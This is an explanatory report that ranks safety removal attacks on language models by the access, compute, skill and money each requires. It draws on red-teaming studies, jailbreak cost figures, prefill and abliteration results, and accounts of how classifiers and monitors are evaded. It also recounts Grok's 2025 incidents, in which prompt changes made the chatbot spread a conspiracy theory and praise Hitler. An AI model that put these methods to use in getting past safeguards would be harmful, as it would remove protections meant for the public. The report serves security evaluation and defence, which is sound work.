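# Ranking safety removal attacks on language models by the resources and access each one requires

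## What safety removal is and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using the text so far to calculate what should come next. This calculation depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The companies that build these models want them to answer nearly every request, but train them to refuse some, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network. A safety removal attack is any method that makes a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse.

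Some of these attacks consist of a paragraph typed into a chat window. Others change the model's weights, which requires a copy of the model and a machine big enough to run it. These differences matter to anyone deciding which safeguards to build or whether to let the public download a model. The resources and access an attack requires are hard to measure because the figure most studies report, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, leaves out nearly all of this information.

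### How a model learns to refuse

A language model rarely refuses anything after its initial training on huge amounts of text. The developer teaches it to refuse by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, here requests paired with refusals. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a harmless subject, fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to refuse maths questions. The model then refused 95.5% of a set of grade-school problems. Some attacks on these refusals restored nearly all of the original accuracy, which showed that the training had made the model refuse but had done little to reduce its ability at maths.

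Developers usually add further rounds of training, which reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. These rounds do not always help the model resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, without changing the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of jailbreak on four successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3. The version with none of this training or fine-tuning answered all 200 harmful test requests within ten tries under every kind of jailbreak. After fine-tuning on example answers, the share answered fell to between 31% and 50%. After the two later rounds, it rose to between 54% and 90%.

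Refusal training changes the model's weights, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can also add outer safeguards. The basic one is a classifier, a second model that reads each request or answer and blocks those it rates as harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research group FAR.AI, also recommends screening the model's hidden reasoning, where harmful content may show up before a code or translation disguises it in the answer. It also recommends monitoring activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing a text. A provider can close the accounts of customers who keep attempting jailbreaks. Once a jailbreak circulates online, the company can see it too and train or filter against it. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected, expecting word-for-word copies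 to work less well.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds: keeping dangerous material out of training or training it away afterwards, training the model to refuse, adding filters and monitors, and controlling who gets access. Publishing a model's weights gives up the last two, because people who download the weights can run the model without them.

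### What each level of access lets a person change

A person using a chat window controls only their own messages. An API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model, gives the customer control over more of the input. The customer can write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service's operator places before the user's messages. As Timm and colleagues point out, the customer can also invent earlier turns of the conversation and the results of tools the model supposedly used. Some APIs also permit prefilling, in which the customer writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from them. All of these techniques change only the input and leave the model itself unaltered.

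A fine-tuning service gives the customer more access. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them and runs it. This lets the customer change the weights without seeing them, while the company can still inspect the examples and filter the traffic. Anyone with the full weights, whether the developer published them or a thief leaked them, can attempt every other kind of attack. Tampering means any attack that changes weights or activations rather than inputs.

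| Access | Inputs | Activations | Weights | Outer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Own messages | No | No | All available to the provider |
| API with system prompt | Own messages, system prompt, invented history, sometimes the start of the reply | No | No | All available to the provider |
| Fine-tuning service | As for the API | No | Only through uploaded training examples | All, plus checks on the examples |
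| Full weights | Everything | Yes | Yes | None |

Researchers differ slightly on which models are vulnerable to weight changes. Dombrowski and colleagues write that these changes threaten only open-weight models, the ones whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups models that have a fine-tuning service with open and leaked ones. That grouping seems better, because once a company sells fine-tuning through a closed API, customers can alter the model's weights without seeing them.

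Finding an attack can also take more access than using it. Some jailbreaks use a model's weights to compute a string of characters that makes the model more likely to answer, and anyone can then paste that string into a prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues computed such strings on a very small open model and tried them on a larger one that stood in for a closed product. The larger model answered 15% of the harmful requests, and more computation did little to raise that.

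### What the attacker spends

Access is one of five resources worth recording for every attack. The others are data (the examples an attacker has to collect or write), computing power, skill, and time. Against a live service, time often amounts to the number of attempts, since each one costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

Laboratories that certify chip cards in the European Union already score each attack on elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the card, access to it, and equipment. They follow a guide from ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, called *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Most of these factors also apply to language models, where the equipment is mainly graphics processors and detailed knowledge of the target largely comes with the weights, but data must be added as a separate factor. The guide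 also usefully distinguishes experts, who can invent an attack or adapt an old one to a new target, from proficient attackers, who can adjust settings in the way a manual describes.

The five requirements cannot always substitute for one another. An attacker who rents a data centre but has no copy of the weights cannot access a model's activations. However, an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know how to train a model may not need to learn, because someone else may already have done the training.

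### Inventing an attack, repeating it, copying it

ENISA splits every attack into two phases and scores each one, with more points meaning a harder attack. Identification means creating the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation means carrying it out on another card, and the scoring assumes that a different person does this by following a written script. Spending more than a month on identification adds five points, while spending that long on exploitation adds eight, presumably because exploitation has to be repeated for every card. If the first attacker extracts a master key common to all the cards, exploitation adds no points, since the script already contains the key.

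Che and colleagues tested several models, including a version of Llama 3 that someone else had already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and put online. A person who downloads such a model doesn't have to supply the data, computing and skill that went into the fine-tuning, and bears only the cost of running it. The developer cannot recall the model. A copied jailbreak against a closed API, by contrast, may work only until the next patch.

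Every attack therefore has three costs: developing it, using it again, and copying it from someone else. Published figures rarely cover all three. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for one leading model at about $58, but this assumes the attacker already has the team's testing software, which includes 67 techniques. ENISA adds its two phases together into one score. For language models it makes more sense to keep them apart, since one skilled person can develop an attack that thousands of unskilled people then use. That is the worst case, because, as the smartcard guide notes, rival criminals may not share their scripts.

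### Why the success rate says little about cost

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, went back to a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older rival 31% on the same model. The newer method had drawn 392 answers for each request and picked the most promising one to be judged. The older method had drawn a single answer. Arithmetic alone can open up a gap like that. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability

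1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

and with *p* at 1% and *K* at 392 this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak at all, to a small Llama 2 model fifty times each. In one configuration 83% of the requests got an answer at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different judge.

Another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes. Suppose two systems each comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it overcounts harmful answers from one system and undercounts them from the other, the two can score 60% and 46%. The test requests can also be poorly chosen. One published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

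Computer security has an older measure of how hard an attack is, the work factor, which is the effort it takes to break a password or cipher. The designer compares it with the resources a likely attacker has. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That will hold off someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under half a second.

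Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this idea to jailbreaks by counting the calculations each attack uses, both on the target and on any helper models. All three attacks reached a 100% success rate on the version of Tulu 3 without refusal training, but the most demanding attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the least demanding to succeed on half the requests. The gap widened with model size in another family, Qwen 2.5. Going from half a billion weights to seven billion multiplied the computation needed by 20 for the most demanding attack and by only 2.8 for the least demanding. Since attackers can choose which attack to use, the least demanding one determines the real work factor.

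Researchers have not yet agreed on what to report instead. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) keeps a single score but gives less credit for successes that took extra queries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for separate figures on how fully the model complied, how severe the result was, what resources the attacker used and how much the settings mattered, along with a curve of successes against number of attempts. Separate figures are better for comparing very different attacks, because computing is only one of the five resources, and an attack that needs very little of it may still be impossible for someone without the weights.

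The work factor is also easier to calculate in the password example than in practice, because it only requires counting the possible four-letter passwords. Nobody can calculate how long it will take to find an undiscovered flaw, so a language model's work factor is an estimate based on the attacks people have tried so far, and one new idea can suddenly lower it.

### The model has to stay useful

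An attacker gains little from a wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues call the loss of accuracy under attack the jailbreak tax, and measure it as a fraction of the model's accuracy before the attack. A model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 45% would have a jailbreak tax of one half. Grading a bomb recipe takes rare expertise, so they used models trained to refuse maths problems. All their jailbreaks got past those refusals. Some that heavily reworked the request cut accuracy by as much as 92%, while one that filled the prompt with example dialogues reduced it very little.

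Jailbreaks reduce the capabilities of stronger models less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and found an average loss of 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. Losses were larger on tasks that need long reasoning, and reached 40% in a preliminary test on a task that the model carried out over many steps. Although some loss remains, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe.

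Tampering can itself degrade a model. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to remove refusals, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly left quality roughly unchanged.

### Unlocking a skill and teaching one

Removing refusal gives the attacker access only to knowledge already in the model. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, which they admit is a rough measure. Across the Llama 3 family, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, and versions with refusal removed complied with up to 95%. The knowledge scores hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for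 the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, on a test where guessing gets 25%. The same attack is therefore far more useful against a large model than a small one, which still has little of the relevant knowledge however often it complies.

Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks is different from removing its safety training. The attacker would have to supply the expert material, and someone who has that material needs the model less. Restoring knowledge that a developer has trained a model to suppress falls between the two and is harder to classify. Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress knowledge in a Llama 3 model, and its score on a similar biology test fell from 70% to between 24% and 32%. Fine-tuning undid the leading methods in sixteen steps or fewer. Recovery that quick suggests the knowledge was still in the model, although some of the fine-tuning used biology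 papers and may also have taught it a little.

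## Jailbreak prompts against guarded chatbots: the UK's timed tests

A jailbreak prompt requires less access than any other safety removal attack, since the attacker needs only an account with a chatbot. Most of the effort goes into finding a prompt that works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than thirty leading systems since November 2023, times how long its own experts take to find one. Its staff pose as attackers, a practice called red-teaming, and work with the companies to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

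They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests to the same system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, explains that carrying out a harmful project with a chatbot's help takes many exchanges, so one shocking reply is of little use to a serious attacker. A universal jailbreak can get accurate harmful answers repeatedly.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

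The best-known result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert tried to get help with biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes. The second took over 7 hours, which the Institute reports as about 40 times as long.

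Timing stopped when the expert had a universal jailbreak that made the model comply with a high share of the requests it was trained to refuse. The two finished jailbreaks performed about equally well, so a better attack doesn't explain the longer search. The Institute says its universal jailbreaks generally get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small. In these two tests, however, it measured only compliance, which it warns doesn't show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could have used it.

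The two times behind the factor of 40 measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, presumably because the public ones no longer worked. In the terms used for smartcards, the 10 minutes is close to the effort of copying an attack, while the 7 hours is the effort of inventing one. Anyone who got hold of the second jailbreak could probably have used it in minutes too. The second system was still an improvement, because someone who could only copy attacks could break into the first system but, at the time of the test, apparently not the second.

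Time is also an incomplete measure of effort, and Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric". It leaves out what the experts already knew. Davies's team had been attacking these systems for two years and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on specific safeguards. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The figure also doesn't include how many requests the expert sent, what they cost, or whether an ordinary customer's account would have stayed open through seven hours of jailbreak attempts. The Institute offers the two systems as an example of progress, but they are too few to establish how fast safeguards are improving in general.

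### Why the time varies so much

Other tests by the same team show how much depends on the target. Davies gives these approximate times:

| What differed | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Provider, among recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Type of request, on the same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |

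The gap between types of request exists because companies build some safeguards for a single subject. A classifier trained to spot questions about dangerous pathogens won't catch requests for help with fraud. According to the Institute, subjects with few innocent uses may also be easier to defend, since a filter can block them without annoying many customers. Coverage is incomplete even within one subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while people on social media are posting offensive replies from the same model.

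Open-weight models were jailbroken much faster than well-defended closed ones, in about the same time as the worst-defended closed systems. A published summary of Davies's talk puts the difference at a factor of fifteen, though Davies gave no such figure in the talk. Removing the refusals is a more natural attack on open-weight models than prompting, because anyone with the weights can do it easily.

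More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the effect was far too small to produce a 40-fold change. The Institute checked this with data from a public competition, run jointly with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents in many situations. It compared how well each model resisted a selection of those attacks with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

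The Institute concludes that robustness comes mostly from the money and effort a company puts into its defences. That fits the data, although the competition covered a wide range of attacks on agents and can't directly explain the biological misuse times. Greater capability can also weaken a defence. If the main model understands an obscure language or encoding that the smaller model monitoring it doesn't, an attacker can use it to evade the monitor.

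More recent tests suggest that the gap between providers has persisted. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques against four leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 test requests in any one of five subjects, which covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, FAR.AI estimates in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that an attacker using this method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

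Newer models were not always safer. Combinations chosen by an expert included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a different measure, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, its reports from November 2026 give 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the first and about 50 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success is much less than a universal jailbreak, but the calculation shows why a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection unless something also limits the number of attempts.

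### How a provider raises the cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented of the outer safeguards that companies put around their models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in a 2025 paper. They began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of the kinds of content to block and the similar but harmless kinds to allow. A language model used this list to generate many example requests and answers, including translated and disguised ones, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, the company can revise the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

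Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders a reward for a single jailbreak that would get full answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be useful as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version, which raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In February 2025, Anthropic put a similar version online as a public challenge. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

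The 3,000 hours were therefore spent attacking a stricter system than customers would have tolerated. They are also hard to compare with the Institute's seven hours, because the 3,000 hours are the combined time of many people of mixed ability who all failed, while the seven hours are the time one expert took to succeed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version designed to reduce both false refusals and computation. The system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own when the request has disguised its meaning. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Part of the system reads the main model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. The design uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single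 large classifier on every conversation, and it refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, it resisted universal jailbreaks better than earlier versions.

OpenAI takes a similar approach with its GPT-5.6 models, according to the safety documentation it published with them in 2026. It trains the model to refuse and trains the classifiers separately, so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both. The model's own refusals became slightly less reliable, with GPT-5.6 Sol responding safely to 94.3% of test requests in the most severe biological category, down from 95.8% for its predecessor, though it wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests. Timm and colleagues still found no universal jailbreak for it, which suggests that the layers around the model provided much of the protection.

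OpenAI worries more about a long series of bad answers than about a single one. It assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, specific help when things went wrong, so frequent refusals and account bans would get in the way. A cyberattack might take a model dozens or hundreds of steps, and OpenAI argues that the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially if every step needs its own jailbreak. That is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. In that case, an attacker who gets past the safeguards nine times out of ten would complete fifty steps in a row only about once in 200 attempts. If the attacker can retry the failed step, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Bans make each failure a bigger setback, while a universal jailbreak removes the need to find a new one for every step.

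Several companies also search for universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, which the Institute counts among the reasons for the progress it has seen. Some pay outsiders to report them. A patch limits how long a jailbreak lasts, though it doesn't make the next one harder to invent. None of this stops a determined expert, and the Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has reported testing. It still considers strong defences worthwhile, partly because the delay they cause gives society time to prepare.

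### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look much stronger than it is if its designers test it only against a fixed list of old attacks, because real attackers can try others. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against hidden instructions in documents that a model reads. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search as well as human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this as evidence that the original tests hadn't properly counted the attacker's effort.

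Training against one kind of attack can leave a model weaker against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training against jailbreaks in natural language. Within ten tries, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of characters got answers to 36% of harmful requests from the original model and 67% from the version with extra safety training.

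These results may not carry over to commercial systems, because many of the 12 defences were research prototypes and a company can ban accounts and change its filters during an attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the Institute's main result from that year, describes an automated search that produces universal jailbreaks without access to the weights. The search succeeded against two commercial systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. Earlier public attacks on those systems had taken a great deal of human effort. The search developed a jailbreak on a single question, and that jailbreak also worked on many questions not used in the search.

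| Target | Cost of developing the jailbreak | Queries sent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | $330 | 660,000 |
| GPT-5's input classifier | $210 | 800,000 |

This attack costs very little in dollars, much less than the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated for the strongest models. The two figures are compatible because they cover different generations of models and different kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues estimated the price of trying ready-made combinations until one works, and deliberately left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, as this one does. An attacker who learns from each failure can spend far less.

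The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than their price. At one query per second, 660,000 of them would take more than seven and a half days. An automated search also has to learn which requests a classifier blocks, so presumably a large share of the queries would trigger it. A classifier that checks each conversation separately can't detect this pattern, but a company that counts blocked requests per customer would almost certainly notice it. The attacker would then have to spread the search over many accounts, which would take more organisation and more money than $330. How much more is uncertain and depends on how closely the company is watching.

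Davies expects this competition to continue. Each time defenders have made progress over the past two years, the Institute's team has developed more sophisticated attacks.

### The cost in computing operations

Hours and dollars both depend on who is attacking and what tools they own. The operation counts that Ehghaghi and colleagues use avoid this problem. They estimate that a model uses about 2 × *N* × *L* operations to process a text, where *N* is the number of weights and *L* is the length of the text in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model with 7 billion weights that writes an answer of 250 tokens therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. (Here TFLOPs are a total. The same abbreviation often describes a processor's speed.)

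Their main measure is the compute to 50% risk. Suppose an attacker makes up to *k* tries at each harmful request and stops as soon as one works. Let *R*(*k*) be the share of requests that the model has answered by then, and *C*(*k*) the average number of operations spent per request, including the requests that never succeeded. The compute to 50% risk is then

*C*₅₀ = min { *C*(*k*) : *R*(*k*) ≥ 0.5 }

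It is the average amount spent per request when the attack first succeeds on half of them. The researchers allowed at most ten tries and assigned a value of infinity to any attack that hadn't succeeded on half the requests by then.

Three attacks were tested on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Gradient search is the one that uses the weights to find an effective string of characters. In the rewriting attack, a second language model keeps revising the request in response to the target's replies. Templates are ready-made wordings that an attacker wraps around any request.

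| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Compute to 50% risk | Requests answered within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

Gradient search needed about 17.5 times as much computation as templates and worked less often. It uses more computation because it tests many candidate changes at every step. It also requires access to the model's weights, while templates work through any chat window.

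All these amounts are tiny, however, so computing power doesn't stop people from jailbreaking a model of this size. A full run of up to ten tries on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for gradient search, and 30 minutes to an hour for the other two attacks. That is about one to three minutes per request for gradient search and 9 to 18 seconds for the others, so each request would cost a few cents at most on a rented machine.

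The measure has limits for guarded chatbots. The models in this study had no classifiers around them and nobody watching for abuse. The researchers didn't adapt their attacks to any defence, and they note that doing so would probably reduce the computation needed. Counting operations also leaves out human work. Templates need little computation partly because somebody else has already spent time writing them, and the 22.8 TFLOPs don't include that time. The measure does show the same unevenness between subjects that the Institute found in its timed tests. On the Qwen3-4B model with extra safety training, the computation needed for templates to reach 50% varied about fivefold between subjects, with harassment well protected and cybercrime poorly protected. The researchers suspect that the training data contained many more examples of some subjects than of others.

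### What a jailbreaker pays for

To jailbreak a strong closed system, an attacker needs an ordinary account, a handful of test questions, very little computing power and perhaps a few hundred dollars in fees, as well as skill and time. In the FAR.AI test, skill made a large difference. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations put together from the same set by an experienced red-teamer who knew which ones work well together. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

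All 500 of the expert's combinations failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting past these models takes a different skill, the ability to invent new attacks. This fits ENISA's distinction between proficient attackers and experts, since a proficient attacker can get past the weaker systems while the stronger ones seem to require an expert. The difference matters less if a weaker model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another.

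An expert's work can become a tool that others use. The Institute's researchers presumably spent far longer than seven hours inventing their automated attack, but after that each new jailbreak cost a few hundred dollars. Anyone who copies a finished jailbreak avoids even that cost. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed in November 2026 to grade jailbreaks on how easy they are to deploy, as well as on how much capability they unlock and how widely they apply. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, a standard scoring system for software flaws.

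Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the company patches it. After that, jailbreaking the chatbot takes an expert's time again. An attacker with a serious purpose therefore has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since a private one may last until the attacker's own use exposes it.

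## Changing the system prompt or the start of the reply

Someone who controls the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour for everyone who uses it without changing the model's weights, whereas a jailbreak prompt affects only the attacker's own conversation. In 2025 this happened to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person, but it said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts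 and promised new checks on what employees could modify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). That suggests an insider made the edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

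Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own update to code upstream of the bot. The update was active for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to the content of X users' posts, including extremist ones, according to the xAI statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports more specifically that an outdated instruction was accidentally included in the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering. Users may have made things worse, since Musk complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user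 prompts".

Both changes went through xAI's own systems, which requires operator access. An outsider would have had to break into the company or recruit an employee to get it. As far as anyone knows, nobody made the edits to get answers to forbidden requests, so the incidents weren't strictly safety removal attacks. But they show how much such an edit can affect. xAI said the July fault was independent of the underlying language model, yet the chatbot behaved differently for the public until the company undid the change.

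### Why standing instructions have so much influence

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. If *s* is the system prompt, *x* the user's messages and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ₋₁ the reply so far, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token as

*P*(*y*ₜ | *s*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Changing *s* can therefore change every probability in every reply without changing the weights. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point about Grok in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word".

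Developers deliberately train models to follow the system prompt, because businesses want to give a model a role, a tone and a list of things to avoid. A model that ignored its system prompt would be harder to misuse in this way, but also much less useful.

Three groups can write a system prompt. The provider writes the one for its own chatbot. A business customer writes one for its own service, and Anthropic's API requires no special permission for this, since Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists the system prompt as an optional field in each request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write, replace or delete the prompt.

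This attack needs no training examples and no more computing power than running the model normally. Writing instructions in plain language takes little skill, though getting a well-defended model to follow hostile ones may take some trial and error. The important difference is that an API customer sends the hostile instructions to the provider with every request, while nobody else sees them when a person runs the model at home.

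### Missing default prompts and repeated tries

Some safety measures exist only in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that the company largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai. Business customers write their own prompts, so they presumably don't get that fix unless they copy it. Anthropic says it is working on the same problems in training, which would protect users whatever the prompt contains.

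Open-weight models had a broader version of this weakness. In 2023, researchers found that several of them refused much less reliably once someone dropped the default system prompt and varied the sampling settings, which control how often the program picks a next token other than the most likely one. When it does so often, a model that usually begins with a refusal will sometimes begin differently.

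Later models vary widely in how well they withstand repeated asking, even at their default sampling settings. The best evidence comes from a baseline test in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), which put each of 179 clearly harmful requests to each model 115 times without any attack. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of the requests. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also answered a large share, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently. The test used only default settings, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by varying them, though there would be little left to gain on the weaker models.

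### Writing the first words of the reply

Prefilling takes advantage of the same dependence on earlier text, but at a more sensitive place. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first *k* tokens, and the model makes its first choice at position *k* + 1:

*y*ₖ₊₁ ~ *P*( · | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ)

Here *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*ₖ are the attacker's words. Refusal training often works mainly by making refusal likely at the very beginning of a reply. If the reply already starts with agreement, a refusal is less likely to follow. The model has no separate record of who wrote those opening words.

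Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, using 23 strategies for writing the start of the reply. Each strategy had five variants per request, which gave the attacker up to 115 tries. Most of the requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success only if two other models both rated it highly enough.

The researchers examined six large recent models most closely. On five of them, the attack got answers to between 74% and more than 90% of the requests when it used the single best strategy for each model. With all 23 strategies available, the share came close to 100%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. The choice of opening mattered more than model size. Averaged over the six models, the most effective strategy succeeded on 73.7% of requests, and a generic phrase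 of agreement succeeded on 19.6%.

Two models were more resistant at first. The table compares them under different kinds of prefill and after abliteration, a weight edit that suppresses the internal signal that refusal depends on.

| Share of harmful requests answered | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Best single general strategy | 92% | 32% |
| All 23 general strategies | 99% or more | 75% |
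| Prefill written for that model | 92% | 55% |
| Abliterated version, no prefill | 98% | 78% |

Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before the final answer. When the prefill came at the start of that working, OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused most requests, and all the general strategies together succeeded on only 25%. The table's much higher figures for general strategies come from prefills that skipped the working. On several other models, including Qwen3-Next Thinking, the harmful material typically appeared in the working, often followed by a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because the person running one can read everything it writes.

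The abliterated versions had five tries per request to reach their scores, while the 23 prefilling strategies together had 115. Editing the weights is therefore more reliable per attempt, though prefilling doesn't require changing them.

### What prefilling costs the attacker

An attacker who has the weights needs only a little code to prefill a reply. Writing good openings takes more work, but Struppek and colleagues did most of it with a freely available model whose refusals someone else had already removed. The two prefills written for particular models took more skill because the researchers had to study how each model normally begins its replies, though they report doing no extensive prompt engineering for the GPT-OSS prefill.

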